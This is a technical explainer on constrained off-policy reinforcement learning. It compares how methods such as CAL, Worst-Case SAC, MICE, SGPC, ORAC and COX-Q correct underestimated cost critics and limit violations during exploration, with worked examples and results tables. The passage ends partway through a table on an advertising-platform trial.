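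The effect of underestimation depends on how the method uses its cost estimates. PPO-Lagrangian updates the multiplier λ from measured cost, so a critic that underestimates cost can distort the policy update but not λ. In CPO, the critic's errors also affect the predicted cost of each update. Gao and colleagues consider underestimation a key cause of violations during training, while Milosevic and colleagues blamed CPO's violations on noisy advantage estimates. The two explanations are compatible, because selection can only produce a bias if the estimates are noisy.

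### When one critic predicts both reward and cost

Some agents use a single critic, with no separate one for cost. It predicts the total reward minus a fixed penalty for each hazard contact. Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023) studied this case in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using 24 combinations of robot, task, obstacles and penalty in Safety Gym.

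SAC and TD3 usually collected reward well only when the penalty was so small that they almost ignored cost. With larger penalties, they tended to give cost more weight than the researchers' method did, and performed worse overall. Both algorithms underestimated the combined value in every environment with a Point or Car robot, but results varied for the four-legged Doggo.

A critic that predicts reward minus penalties as a single value can underestimate that value by overestimating cost. If an action will earn a reward of 10 and incur penalties of 6, its combined value is 4. A prediction of 3 could mean that the critic underestimates the reward or overestimates the penalties. SAC and TD3 take the lower of two predictions, which makes a combined critic pessimistic about both reward and cost.

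Markowitz and colleagues attribute the poor balance partly to off-policy agents' tendency to give too much weight to experience from early in training, when they are still unskilled. A robot that can't yet reach its goal can still run into hazards, so its first data may contain plenty of cost and little reward. Periodically resetting the networks while keeping the replay buffer reduced the critics' errors and improved learning. But each reset makes the agent temporarily worse at its task, and the researchers warn that this may be unsuitable when the total cost of training matters.

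The researchers then tested the same algorithms with separate critics and a multiplier, λ. They set the cost limit to half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent and adjusted λ using the average cost over the most recent training epoch. All the methods reached the target cost, but SAC and TD3 earned less reward than the researchers' own method.

Measured costs can therefore keep a policy near its limit even when the critics are inaccurate, though the remaining errors reduce reward. However, this limit was fairly lenient. SAC-Lag exceeded the limit on four of the eight speed and navigation tasks in the previous section, where it probably also used measured costs.

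## How can cost estimates be corrected, and what reward is lost?

If a cost critic underestimates cost, its estimates need to be raised, but raising them too much needlessly reduces the policy's reward. The main correction methods differ in where they add cost and whether the added amount shrinks as the critic improves.

### An ensemble of cost critics

Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), by Wu and colleagues, builds on SAC-Lag and replaces the single cost critic with an ensemble of four or six. The critics have the same design and learn from the same data, but they start from different random weights. Where the buffer holds many similar transitions, training brings their predictions close together. Where it holds few, the critics can disagree, and CAL treats their disagreement as a sign that the estimate is unreliable. It replaces Q_c with an upper confidence bound (UCB):

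Q_UCB(s, a) = mean + k × (standard deviation),

where both quantities come from the critics' predictions for the same state and action.

Suppose three critics predict costs of 3, 4 and 5, and the discounted limit is 4.5. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.82. With k = 0.5 the bound is 4.41, so the policy appears to meet the limit and λ falls. With k = 2 the bound is 5.63, so λ rises. If all three critics predicted 4, the bound would be 4 for any k. With two critics and k = 1, the bound is the higher of the two predictions, whereas TD3 uses the lower of two predictions for reward.

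CAL uses the bound to update the actor and λ, but trains each critic on its own targets without the added margin. If the targets included the margin, it would accumulate through bootstrapping. At γ = 0.99, adding 0.4 to the predicted future cost in every target would eventually raise the predictions by about 40.

In the previous section's example of ten actions that each have a true cost of 5, a single critic's lowest prediction averaged 3.46. If four critics make independent errors of the same size, averaging their predictions raises this figure to 4.23. Adding the margin raises it to about 4.6 with k = 0.5 and about 5.4 with k = 2.

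The margin helps most with unfamiliar actions. In the version of the example with one unfamiliar action, the policy chose that action 46 per cent of the time. Averaging four critics doesn't change that share, because it shrinks the errors for every action by the same factor. The margin penalises the action on which the critics disagree, which reduces the share to about 21 per cent with k = 0.5 and about 2 per cent with k = 2. Critics trained on the same data share some errors, which neither averaging nor the margin can detect.

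### A penalty that reacts immediately

CAL's second change reduces the swings around the limit. The actor maximises the average of Q_r minus

λ(Q_UCB − d) + (b/2)(Q_UCB − d)²,

where Q_UCB is also an average over the batch and b sets the strength of the quadratic penalty. If the bound is below the limit by more than λ/b, CAL drops both cost terms and the actor pursues only reward. In the actor's gradient, this amounts to replacing λ with

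max(0, λ + b(Q_UCB − d)).

Suppose λ is 0.5, b is 10 and the limit is 2.5. If the bound rises to 2.6, the effective multiplier immediately becomes 1.5. If the bound falls to 2.47, the effective multiplier drops to 0.2 before λ itself falls. The extra term works like the proportional term in PID control, and λ works like the integral term.

Wu and colleagues prove that, near a locally optimal policy, a combined measure of how fast the policy and λ are changing keeps decreasing if b is large enough. The proof treats training as continuous, so it doesn't cover large individual updates.

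A steadier policy should also improve the cost estimates. As the robot collects more data around the behaviour it has settled on, the critics' estimates differ less there and the margin shrinks, so the policy can use more of its cost allowance. On Hopper and a Point robot's button task, the differences between the critics' estimates fell towards zero during training, and the bound moved towards the cost measured in test episodes. The second result matters more because the critics can produce similar estimates that are all wrong.

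### What each part of CAL contributes

Wu and colleagues varied k from 0 to 2 on Hopper and on button tasks with the Point and Car robots. With k = 0, the final policies exceeded the cost limit on both button tasks, even though CAL still averaged several critics and used the quadratic penalty. Larger values of k generally reduced cost in training and testing, but too large a value also limited reward.

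They then varied b from 0 to 1,000 on the same tasks. Without the penalty, performance oscillated severely, which harmed both reward and constraint satisfaction. Too strong a penalty slowed the improvement in reward because it pushed the policy back whenever the bound exceeded the limit, so the margin took longer to shrink.

The two parts work better together. CAL with k = 0.5 had fewer violations and smaller swings in training than a version with k = 2 and no penalty. Stabilising the policy therefore allowed a smaller margin, which restricts reward less.

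Using more critics took more computation and generally lowered cost, but the benefit was clear only on a harder button task with the Car robot. The margin needed little tuning, since k = 0.5 worked on eight of the nine benchmark tasks. The penalty strength ranged from 10 to 1,000, and finding a suitable value on a real robot could require several training runs, each with violations.

On these nine tasks, CAL outperformed CVPO, Worst-Case SAC and SAC with PID control with limited data, in runs of 100,000 to 500,000 steps. CAL also made more updates per step than the other methods do by default, although raising their update ratios had not improved their constraint satisfaction in the separate test. The nine tasks were made easier to learn by using the simplified navigation layouts and, in locomotion, speed itself as the cost.

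### Constraining the worst outcomes

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (Worst-Case SAC), which Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) introduced in *WCSAC*, constrains the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes (the CVaR), as off-policy TRC does. Its safety critic estimates the distribution of future cost. With a bell curve, the constraint uses

mean + 1.75 × (standard deviation) at α = 0.1,

and this value also determines whether λ rises or falls. At α = 1 the second term disappears and the method is equivalent to SAC-Lag.

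The formula resembles CAL's bound, but CAL's standard deviation measures how much the critics' estimates differ, which more data can reduce. The standard deviation in Worst-Case SAC measures how much the cost itself varies from one outcome to another, and this variation remains even when the critic is perfect. For example, if a policy's discounted cost has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the limit is 2.5, the mean must stay below about 1.62. The agent can then average about 16 hazard contacts per episode instead of 25. This restriction remains unless the policy's cost becomes less variable.

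That reduction is appropriate if the aim is to prevent very costly episodes. It corrects underestimation less directly, because a critic can underestimate both the mean and the spread. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) warn that the bell curve may underestimate cost. Their alternative, quantile regression, learns cost levels such as the one that 90 per cent of outcomes stay below, so it can represent a long tail of rare accidents. It produced more conservative behaviour and good risk control in complex environments.

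Other researchers have found Worst-Case SAC less successful. In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained it for 10 million steps on goal tasks with the Point and Car robots. It had fewer violations than SAC-Lag but earned much less reward. Wu and colleagues found that Worst-Case SAC's variance estimate, which relies on bootstrapping, was less stable than the variance of an ensemble. They suggest this may partly explain why CAL performed better.

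*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) combines quantiles with measured costs. It updates λ using the CVaR of recent episode costs, so an error in the critic cannot directly move λ in the wrong direction. It also adds noise when training the reward critics to keep them diverse. The method had the lowest cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with competitive rewards, and reduced cost by 19 to 63 per cent on the speed tasks. However, measured tail costs are noisy. If α is 0.1 and the CVaR is calculated from 20 episodes, it is the average of only the worst two.

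### A memory of unsafe states

Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), by Gao and colleagues, adds cost near states where the agent has already incurred some. It stores the costly states from the previous iteration in a memory. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar stored states and computes an intrinsic cost:

c_I = √(sum of ξ / (distance² + ξ)), with ξ = 0.001.

If ten stored states are at a distance of 0.1, each contributes about 0.09 and c_I is about 0.95. If they are at a distance of 1, c_I is about 0.1. MICE saves computation by compressing the states before comparing them. It also normalises the result. In the navigation tasks, a state describes the distance and direction of nearby hazards, so the memory can in principle help even when the floor layout changes.

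The intrinsic cost then enters the critic's target:

c + βc_I + γQ_c(s′, a′).

Unlike CAL, MICE lets bootstrapping spread the addition to earlier states, so the weight β needs careful control. MICE compares the critic's prediction with the discounted cost of recent trajectories. If the prediction is too low, β increases, and if it is too high, β decreases:

β ← max(0, γⁿ(β − αε / c_I)).

Here ε is the prediction minus the measured cost, α is a step size and n is the number of updates so far. At γ = 0.99, γⁿ is below 0.01 after 500 updates. Taken literally, the formula therefore removes the correction over time even if the critic still underestimates cost.

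Gao and colleagues' proof that the estimates converge to the true cost requires this fading. It also assumes a finite number of states and actions, infinitely many visits to each state-action pair, and a table of values instead of a neural network. They also prove that the cost after each update is bounded by CPO's bound minus I, the expected discounted sum of βc_I, because MICE in effect lowers the cost limit by that amount. If the added cost averages 0.01 per step, I is 1, and with the earlier numbers the allowed excess falls only from about 140 to about 139. This improvement holds only approximately, because the theorem defines I for the new policy but its proof computes I from states that the old policy visited.

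The experiments are stronger evidence for MICE than the bound is. Gao and colleagues added MICE to CPO and to a PID multiplier method, and trained each version for 10 million steps with six random seeds on four navigation tasks and four speed tasks with a cost limit of 25. MICE greatly reduced violations and earned reward similar to or higher than the baselines'. On the speed tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. It was as safe on those tasks as Saute and Simmer, two methods designed for zero violations, and earned more reward.

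Two further tests by Gao and colleagues help explain the improvement. In the first, they replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. Adding the same amount everywhere makes the critic more pessimistic but doesn't help it distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. In the second, they used the higher of two cost critics' estimates. This reduced underestimation but didn't eliminate it, which they attribute to correlation between the critics. MICE's estimates were closer to the true cost on both goal tasks, and its policies were safer and earned more reward.

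All these tests were on-policy, so they don't show whether MICE works with a replay buffer. MICE's memory is also meant to match the current policy. Each iteration replaces the stored states, and a trust region keeps the new policy close to the one that collected them. An off-policy version could keep costly states for much longer, but β would still require accurate cost measurements for a policy that changes after every step.

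### Pulling the actor towards safer actions

The Safety-Guiding Policy Constraint (SGPC) uses the cost critic to suggest safer actions during training. For each stored state, Liu, Zhang and Cong take the actor's current action a and generate 15 small random changes to it in the speed tasks, or 63 in the navigation tasks. They add the option of no change and choose the Δa with the lowest value of

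0.1 × |Δa| + max(0, Q_c(s, a + Δa) − g − d),

where |Δa| is the total size of the change and g is a correction to the critic.

Suppose g is zero, the limit is 2.5 and the actor's action has a predicted cost of 3.5, so its score is 1.0. A change of size 0.2 with a predicted cost of 3.1 scores 0.62, and a change of size 0.4 with a predicted cost of 2.9 scores 0.44. SGPC chooses the second change because it has the lowest score, even though its predicted cost still exceeds the limit. If the original action has a predicted cost below 2.5, no change can improve the score.

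The actor then updates on an equal mixture of the ordinary SAC-Lag or TD3-Lag objective and a second objective. The second evaluates reward and cost at the suggested action and adds a penalty μ|Δa|, which pulls the actor towards that action. The multiplier μ grows whenever SGPC finds a safer action and never decreases, so the penalty returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again. The robot always executes the actor's original action.

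The correction g is the critic's average prediction over a batch minus the discounted cost measured in the current epoch. If the critic predicts 1.5 on average and the measured cost is 2.3, g is −0.8. SGPC then adds 0.8 to every prediction before comparing it with the limit, so an action with a predicted cost of 2.0 would count as unsafe.

Liu, Zhang and Cong describe this as a heuristic, because the two averages cover different states and different lengths of time. A single number also cannot correct the ranking of actions. If the critic underestimates the cost of a dangerous action by 3 and slightly overestimates the cost of many safe ones, g could be zero. In the published algorithm, the correction doesn't apply to λ, which depends on the predicted cost of the suggested action. That action should be safer than the one the robot takes, so λ may be too low and μ has to compensate.

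In an ablation that kept the search for safer actions but removed the pull (the μ|Δa| term), the TD3 version exceeded the cost limit on all three test tasks. The SAC version stayed within the limit, but its reward fell from 2,886 to 1,580 on the ant task and from 2,831 to 861 on Walker2d.

### How much reward does caution cost?

The table adds SAC-SGPC's results to the earlier comparison on eight tasks, with five training runs per method and a cost limit of 25. The last column gives the highest reward among the five baselines (SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag, their PID versions and CVPO), counting only those with an average cost within the limit.

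| Task | Cost, SAC-Lag | Reward, SAC-Lag | Cost, SAC-SGPC | Reward, SAC-SGPC | Best reward of a baseline within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 22.1 | 1,331 | 7.0 | 2,886 | 2,540 |
| HalfCheetah | 195.3 | 3,322 | 0.0 | 2,658 | 2,521 |
| Hopper | 17.1 | 932 | 4.0 | 1,121 | 1,244 |
| Walker2d | 27.1 | 921 | 1.5 | 2,831 | 2,680 |
| Humanoid | 0.5 | 5,974 | 0.0 | 6,006 | 5,974 |
| Point robot, goal | 21.3 | 20.6 | 12.6 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
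| Car robot, goal | 25.9 | 34.8 | 13.0 | 31.8 | 34.8 |
| Point robot, buttons | 26.9 | 32.6 | 14.4 | 29.4 | 35.2 |

On HalfCheetah, SGPC reduced the average cost from 195.3 to 0.0 and the reward by 20 per cent. SAC-Lag earned part of its reward by breaking the speed limit, so the 20 per cent drop isn't a fair measure of the reward lost by being cautious. Among methods that met the limit, SAC-SGPC earned the most reward. It also earned more than SAC-Lag on all four tasks where SAC-Lag met the limit.

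Compared with the best baseline that stayed within the cost limit, SAC-SGPC's reward ranged from 10 per cent lower to 14 per cent higher on the speed tasks. On the navigation tasks it was 4 to 16 per cent lower, and the policies used only about half of their cost allowance. This caution may explain part of the gap. But the comparison also favours the baselines, because the best of five was chosen after the results were known, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

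The TD3 version sometimes lost more reward. On Hopper, its average cost was only 0.7, but its reward was 827, a third below that of the best baseline that stayed within the cost limit. But keeping cost far below the limit doesn't always reduce reward, as SAC-SGPC's results on Walker2d and the humanoid show.

An occasional failed run can also lower the average reward, which can be mistaken for an effect of caution. With a cost limit of 5, SAC-SGPC's reward on the Point robot's goal task was 18.7 with a standard deviation of 9.7. One run with a reward near zero and four near 23 would produce almost exactly these figures. At the normal limit of 25, four of the five alternative settings for the number or size of the sampled actions gave similar results, with average rewards between 19 and 20 and standard deviations of about 10. The 25.6 in the table may therefore overstate the method's reliability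 on this task.

Hopper's cost also varied with the number of candidate actions. It was 4.0 with 16 candidates, 41.9 with 64, 18.9 with 256 and 1.0 with 1,024. More candidates give the method more chances to choose an action whose cost is underestimated, but the lack of a steady trend suggests that differences between training runs mattered more.

This comparison didn't include CAL or Worst-Case SAC. CAL's own experiments used different navigation layouts and speed costs, so the two sets of results cannot show whether CAL or SGPC loses less reward.

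### When the data contain no warning

These methods all depend on learned estimates or past accidents, so they can miss a danger that the agent has never encountered. Suppose a robot has always passed a pillar on the left, and passing it on the right has a true cost of 6. Three critics trained without data from the right-hand route predict costs of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. CAL's bound with k = 2 is 1.16, and k would have to be about 61 to reach the true cost. Worst-Case SAC has the same problem if its critic predicts a low average and a narrow spread. SGPC treats the action as safe and doesn't search for an alternative, unless costs elsewhere have raised its correction.

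When costs are sparse, the critics' estimates can easily be similar but wrong early in training. This probably explains why CAL failed to overestimate cost early on in the Point robot's button task. The ensemble helps identify unreliable estimates only if the critics' different starting weights lead to different predictions for unfamiliar states and actions.

MICE can detect an unfamiliar danger if it resembles one in memory. For example, a pillar on the right may produce sensor readings close enough to those from an earlier collision for MICE to detect the danger. But a new kind of hazard, or a collision at an unusually high speed, may resemble nothing in memory, and its intrinsic cost is then almost zero.

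Another approach raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions without relying on disagreement between critics. Zhang, Lin and colleagues propose CDMPO, which trains the cost critic with an extra term that lowers predictions for actions in the buffer and raises them for actions the current policy would choose. If the policy starts to favour the right-hand route, that route's predicted cost rises even if nothing has gone wrong there. On the Car robot's goal task, the term reduced violations during training from 60 to 20 and also improved reward. However, it works only in states in the buffer, and it can discourage new actions that are safe.

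CDMPO had those 60 violations even though, at each step of data collection, it sampled ten actions and executed the one with the lowest predicted cost. With only one sampled action, it had 109. But choosing the lowest prediction favours actions whose cost is underestimated, and the critic learns their real cost only after the robot has taken them, so this precaution cannot prevent the first accident.

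## Does the policy that collects the data stay within the cost limit?

The behaviour policy that collects the data can go well over the cost limit, even when an accurate cost critic helps an off-policy method keep its target policy within the limit.

Suppose a robot drives alongside a hazard for all 1,000 steps of an episode, and touches it in any step where it steers more than two standard deviations to the left of the policy's average action. In tests, methods such as SAC typically use the average action, so the test cost is zero. When the robot samples its actions from the target policy, it touches the hazard about 23 times per episode, just under a limit of 25. If it explores by shifting the average one standard deviation to the left, it touches the hazard about 159 times.

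A critic-based multiplier wouldn't respond to the extra contacts, because Q_c predicts the target policy's cost. A multiplier based on the measured cost of training episodes would respond, but λ would keep rising until the target policy was cautious enough to offset the added cost of exploration. That caution could greatly reduce reward.

On-policy methods avoid this gap, but their training cost can still be high. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHAPO* that the standard problem limits the cost of the final policy, while total training cost includes every policy before it, starting with a random one. Their method computes each policy gradient at a slightly altered version of the current policy, chosen to perform worse. In a simplified analysis, this gives rare unsafe actions more weight in the update. In their experiments, it reduced total failures during training.

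### Optimistic exploration

Off-policy methods explore with a separate policy because random noise is an inefficient way to find better actions. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) describes two problems with SAC and TD3. If the lower of their two reward predictions has a false peak at some action, the policy concentrates around the peak and rarely tries the actions that would expose the error. The noise is also symmetric, so both methods often repeat actions that recent policies have already tried.

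Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), scores actions by an optimistic estimate of reward:

mean prediction + β × (standard deviation between critics).

At every step, OAC shifts the average action in the direction that increases this optimistic estimate fastest, and keeps the amount of randomness the same. The KL divergence between the exploration policy and the target policy can be at most δ. With a single control, such as steering, this allows a shift of up to √(2δ) standard deviations, or one standard deviation at δ = 0.5. OAC uses the shifted policy only to collect data, and the critics and the actor still learn from the cautious estimate.

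The limit on divergence also makes disastrous actions less likely, but OAC has no cost signal. In the hazard example, a shift of one standard deviation raised the cost from 23 to 159.

### ORAC

Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC) adds cost to this scheme. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, built it on Worst-Case SAC, which constrains the average cost of the worst outcomes. ORAC's exploration policy shifts towards actions with a high value of

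optimistic reward − λ′ × (optimistic cost), where λ′ = max(0, λ − (d − optimistic cost)).

When λ is 0.5 and the limit is 1, an optimistic cost of 0.7 gives a λ′ of 0.2, and the agent mostly pursues reward. An optimistic cost of 1.4 gives a λ′ of 0.9.

An optimistic cost estimate is a low one. If three critics predict costs of 3, 4 and 5 for an action, CAL with k = 1 uses an estimate of 4.82, while ORAC's exploration policy with the equivalent setting uses 3.18. Disagreement among the critics therefore makes CAL's actor less likely to choose the action and ORAC's exploration policy more likely to choose it. Trying the action provides real data for training the critics, but the agent incurs the cost even if it turns out to be high.

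The shifts can also be large. McCarthy and colleagues shift the average action by δ standard deviations, starting with δ = 4 and reducing it steadily to zero over training.

A small maze with two routes to a goal illustrates the benefit of constraining the worst episodes and not just the average. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long route always has a cost of 4. With a limit of 5 and a guard probability of 15 per cent, the short route's average cost is 4.7, which meets a constraint on average cost. A constraint on the worst 5 per cent of episodes rules it out because those episodes each have a cost of 20, so the agent should take the long route.

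Worst-Case SAC learned the long route in six of ten runs and ORAC in all ten. When the guard appeared only 10 per cent of the time, Worst-Case SAC learned it in three runs and ORAC in eight. In its other runs, Worst-Case SAC usually got stuck and took neither route, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to an overestimate of the long route's cost. In the first setting, ORAC needed 230,000 steps on average and Worst-Case SAC 308,000, but these averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Worst-Case SAC's six successful runs must therefore have averaged about 180,000 steps, so ORAC's average was lower because it failed less often, not because it learned faster.

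The differences were smaller on two navigation tasks with a Point robot. With a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worse half of episodes, ORAC averaged 9.6 on the button task and Worst-Case SAC averaged 11.9, with nearly equal rewards. Under a stricter constraint on the worst quarter of episodes, both exceeded the limit on the button task.

These figures are all test costs. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration and is meant only to produce a policy that is safe at deployment.

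### The critics in COX-Q

Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning (COX-Q), by Li and colleagues, is designed to keep the exploration policy within the limit as well. It has five reward critics and five cost critics, each predicting a distribution as 25 or 32 quantiles. To compute the critics' targets, COX-Q pools and sorts the quantiles from all five critics of each type. It can then drop the highest quantiles for reward and the lowest for cost. For example, if the pooled cost predictions are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7, their mean is 2. Dropping the lowest prediction raises the mean to 2.5, which counteracts underestimation.

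COX-Q drops five cost quantiles in the speed-limit tasks and none in navigation or driving. Navigation has sparse rewards and costs, and dropping too many quantiles there can slow learning, so the actor and λ instead use a cautious estimate of the worst outcomes, as in Worst-Case SAC.

The method also uses the critics' disagreement to make optimistic estimates for exploration. Pooling trains all the critics towards similar predictions, so they may agree about unfamiliar actions that none of them can predict. Li and colleagues list this as the method's main limitation.

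### Removing the conflict between reward and cost

COX-Q first chooses a direction for the shift using two gradients, g_r and g_c, which measure how the optimistic reward and cost estimates change with the action. If the mean predicted cost is within the limit, the direction is g_r alone, although the published pseudo-code still subtracts λg_c. If the predicted cost is over the limit, COX-Q starts from g_r − λg_c and checks that moving this way would neither lower the estimated reward nor raise the estimated cost.

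Suppose a car is near a hazard and over the cost limit. One unit of throttle would raise the estimated reward by 2 and the estimated cost by 1. One unit of steering away from the hazard would lower the cost by 1 and leave the reward unchanged. With λ = 0.5, the combined gradient is 1.5 for throttle and 0.5 for steering. Following it would raise the cost, because the throttle adds three times as much cost as the steering removes.

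COX-Q removes the part of the gradient that raises cost:

g* = g − (⟨g, g_c⟩ / ⟨g_c, g_c⟩) g_c, where g = g_r − λg_c.

The brackets are inner products weighted by the policy's variance in each control, which is 1 for both controls in this example. The result is 1 for steering and 1 for throttle. The effects on cost now cancel, and the reward estimate still rises.

The same check also prevents shifts that lower the estimated reward. At λ = 4, the combined gradient is 4 for steering and −2 for throttle, so the car would steer away and brake. Braking lowers the estimated reward, so COX-Q removes it and keeps only the steering. This stops a large multiplier from making exploration so cautious that the car never reaches its goal. But if throttle were the car's only control, no direction would satisfy both conditions, and COX-Q would make no shift. The target policy can still learn to brake because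 its updates don't include this check.

### How far to move

COX-Q then decides how far to move in the chosen direction. The shift in the average action is ηΣg*, where Σ is the policy's variance and η is the step length. The trust region sets a maximum η_max, and the cost estimate can shorten the step further. Let r be the room left under the limit, d minus the mean predicted cost, and let s be the rate at which that cost rises as η increases. The rule is

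- η = η_max if s is negative, because the move lowers cost
- η = min(η_max, r/s) if s is positive and there is room left
- η = 0 if s is positive and the predicted cost is already over the limit, or if s is zero.

For example, suppose the cost limit is 1.0, the predicted cost is 0.8, and the steering angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 (variance 0.04). The direction g* is 5, and predicted cost rises by 2 per unit of steering. With δ = 0.5, η_max is 1, which would move the average steering angle by 1 × 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 and raise the predicted cost to 1.2. Since r is 0.2 and s is 2 × 0.04 × 5 = 0.4, the rule gives η = 0.5. This moves the average angle by 0.1 and raises the predicted cost to exactly 1.0.

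If the predicted cost had been 1.1, the agent would have collected data with the unshifted target policy. If steering in that direction had lowered the cost, the agent would have taken the full step.

The rule depends on the critic's accuracy. If the true cost is 1.1 but the critic predicts 0.5, r becomes 0.5 and r/s is 1.25, so the agent takes the full step when it should take none. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't effectively control exploration cost when the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

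In a second adjustment, the agent averages the measured cost of recent transitions in the replay buffer, which nearly match the current policy, and lowers δ when this average is over the limit. When the average is under the limit, δ can rise again up to its maximum. (The published formula has the opposite sign, but Li and colleagues' description of its effect makes the intention clear.) This adjustment also removes a source of noise near the best policy, where g* is close to zero and its sign keeps changing, so the step rule alone would make the agent jump back and forth by the full step length.

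On four speed-limit tasks with ten runs per method, COX-Q's training cost levelled off near the limit, while each baseline exceeded it on at least one task. The limit had no effect on the humanoid, because none of the baselines learned to walk fast enough to reach it. Li and colleagues also tested the quantile critics without directed exploration and with ORAC's exploration rule. Both exploration rules raised training cost, but COX-Q's kept it under the limit. The higher rewards came mainly from the critics.

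### The driving experiment

The driving tests put COX-Q in simulated traffic where other vehicles react to it. In one scenario, the car has to turn left across traffic at an intersection without traffic lights and then change lanes. The others are a T-junction and overtaking on a two-lane highway. The reward is the distance travelled plus 30 for reaching the goal, and every collision, departure from the road or serious rule violation incurs a cost of 10.

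Li and colleagues made these costs equal because the car had learned to drive off the road when doing so had a lower cost than a collision. Serious events also end the episode, because otherwise a car that left the road could stay there until time ran out and fill the replay buffer with uninformative steps.

Each method was trained once for 512,000 steps and tested in 2,000 episodes per scenario. CPPOPID, the on-policy method in the comparison, combines PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. Collisions and departures from the road count as unsafe events in training.

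| Method | Intersection: test collisions | Intersection: unsafe events in training | T-junction: test collisions | T-junction: unsafe events in training | Overtaking: test collisions | Overtaking: unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 183 | 4,969 | 195 | 5,513 | 331 | 3,697 |
| SAC-Lag | 33 | 1,755 | 55 | 1,965 | 194 | 1,570 |
| CAL | 23 | 739 | 36 | 1,675 | 186 | 1,544 |
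| ORAC variant | 18 | 3,589 | 28 | 3,837 | 97 | 3,215 |
| COX-Q | 12 | 1,123 | 21 | 1,794 | 99 | 1,665 |

At the intersection, CPPOPID had the most unsafe events in training and the most collisions in the test. So constraining the policy that collects the data didn't make collection safe. But 512,000 steps is a short run for an on-policy method, and CPPOPID might have performed much better in the test after several million steps.

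The ORAC variant uses the same kind of critics as COX-Q, so comparing them isolates the effect of the exploration rule. During training, COX-Q had 69 per cent fewer unsafe events than the ORAC variant at the intersection and about half as many in the other two scenarios. In the overtaking scenario, the two had almost the same number of test collisions, but the ORAC variant ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 episodes and COX-Q in none.

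CAL and COX-Q are harder to rank because CAL had fewer unsafe events in training and COX-Q had fewer in the test. At the intersection, COX-Q had 384 more unsafe events in training than CAL. In the test it had 14 collisions and departures from the road to CAL's 24, or five fewer per 1,000 trips. If all these events do equal harm, COX-Q would need about 77,000 trips to make up for its extra harm in training. It would need about 16,000 at the T-junction and about 2,700 for overtaking. CAL would therefore do less harm in a car that learns on real roads and then drives little, while COX-Q would do less if the policy is trained once and copied to a large fleet.

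These break-even points are rough because each policy comes from a single training run. The test results for these particular policies are also uncertain, since two equally safe policies would differ by at least as much as 12 and 23 collisions in about 9 per cent of such tests.

No method stayed within the cost limit of 0.01 per episode. Each unsafe event has a cost of 10, so the limit allows only two events in 2,000 episodes. COX-Q had 14 at the intersection, an average cost of 0.07, which is seven times the limit. During training, it had an unsafe event about every 456 steps, or just under two minutes of driving.

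Li and colleagues chose this limit so that the car would exceed it throughout training and the exploration rule would stay in its cautious mode. They also switched off an adjustment based on recent cost that would have reduced exploration to zero. With no room under the limit, the step rule takes either the full step or none. The driving results therefore support removing conflicting gradients and using this all-or-nothing version of the step rule, but they don't show that the rule can use up a cost allowance without exceeding it.

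### When costs are sparse

In the navigation tasks, COX-Q, the version with ORAC's rule and the version without directed exploration performed about equally. One reason is that reward and cost rarely conflicted. On the Point robot's push task, they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. There were also few obstacles and few rewards, so most of the gradients that set the direction were close to zero and the direction was largely random. Because the policies started over the cost limit, the step rule also kept COX-Q's shifts small.

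Sparse costs alone can't explain why the exploration rule didn't help in navigation. The rule made a large difference at the intersection, where COX-Q had an unsafe event in only 0.2 per cent of training steps, while a navigation policy at its limit of 10 incurs a cost in 2.5 per cent of its steps. Reward and cost conflicted much more often at the intersection because of the traffic and the near-zero limit. The navigation critics also underestimated costs early on, which led to violations that no rule based on their predictions could have detected.

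Li and colleagues suggest replaying informative transitions more often to improve the cost estimates. A follow-up, *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026), changes the estimates instead of the exploration rule. When critics disagree about both cost and reward, the two errors are often related, and handling them separately can make the reward estimate too pessimistic. COP-Q keeps the full safety margin on cost and uses the correlation to reduce unnecessary caution about reward.

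### Collecting data with a frozen policy

In some applications the policy can't change at every step. A company may release a new version once a week and use it unchanged until the next release. Wu and colleagues call this the semi-batch setting. The policy that collects the data is then also the deployed product, so its violations of the cost limit affect real users.

A policy that exceeds the cost limit keeps doing so until it is corrected, so infrequent updates increase the total excess. If a policy's cost is 40 per episode against a limit of 25, the excess is 150 when the policy is corrected after ten episodes and 15,000 when it is corrected after 1,000. The larger batch gives a very precise estimate of the policy's cost, but that estimate is available only after all 1,000 episodes have been run.

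Wu and colleagues tested CAL in this setting on a real advertising platform, which bids for slots on behalf of advertisers. Each advertiser sets a target return on investment, the revenue it wants for each unit of spending. The standard bid is the revenue the platform predicts from showing the advertisement, divided by the target return. The policy multiplies this bid by a weight it chooses between 0.5 and 1.5. For example, with predicted revenue of 0.10 and a target return of 4, the standard bid is 0.025. If the advertiser pays its bid, a weight of 1.5 raises the payment to 0.0375 but lowers the expected return to 2.7, below the target. The policy's reward is the total amount advertisers pay, so it has an incentive to bid too much.

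The trial covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records over four weeks. Each week the platform collected 51.2 million records with a fixed policy, then updated the policy once using a sample of the stored data. Advertisers switched between policies from different algorithms to even out differences between customers. The table gives normalised total payments, then the rate at which the policies missed the target return.

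| Method | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
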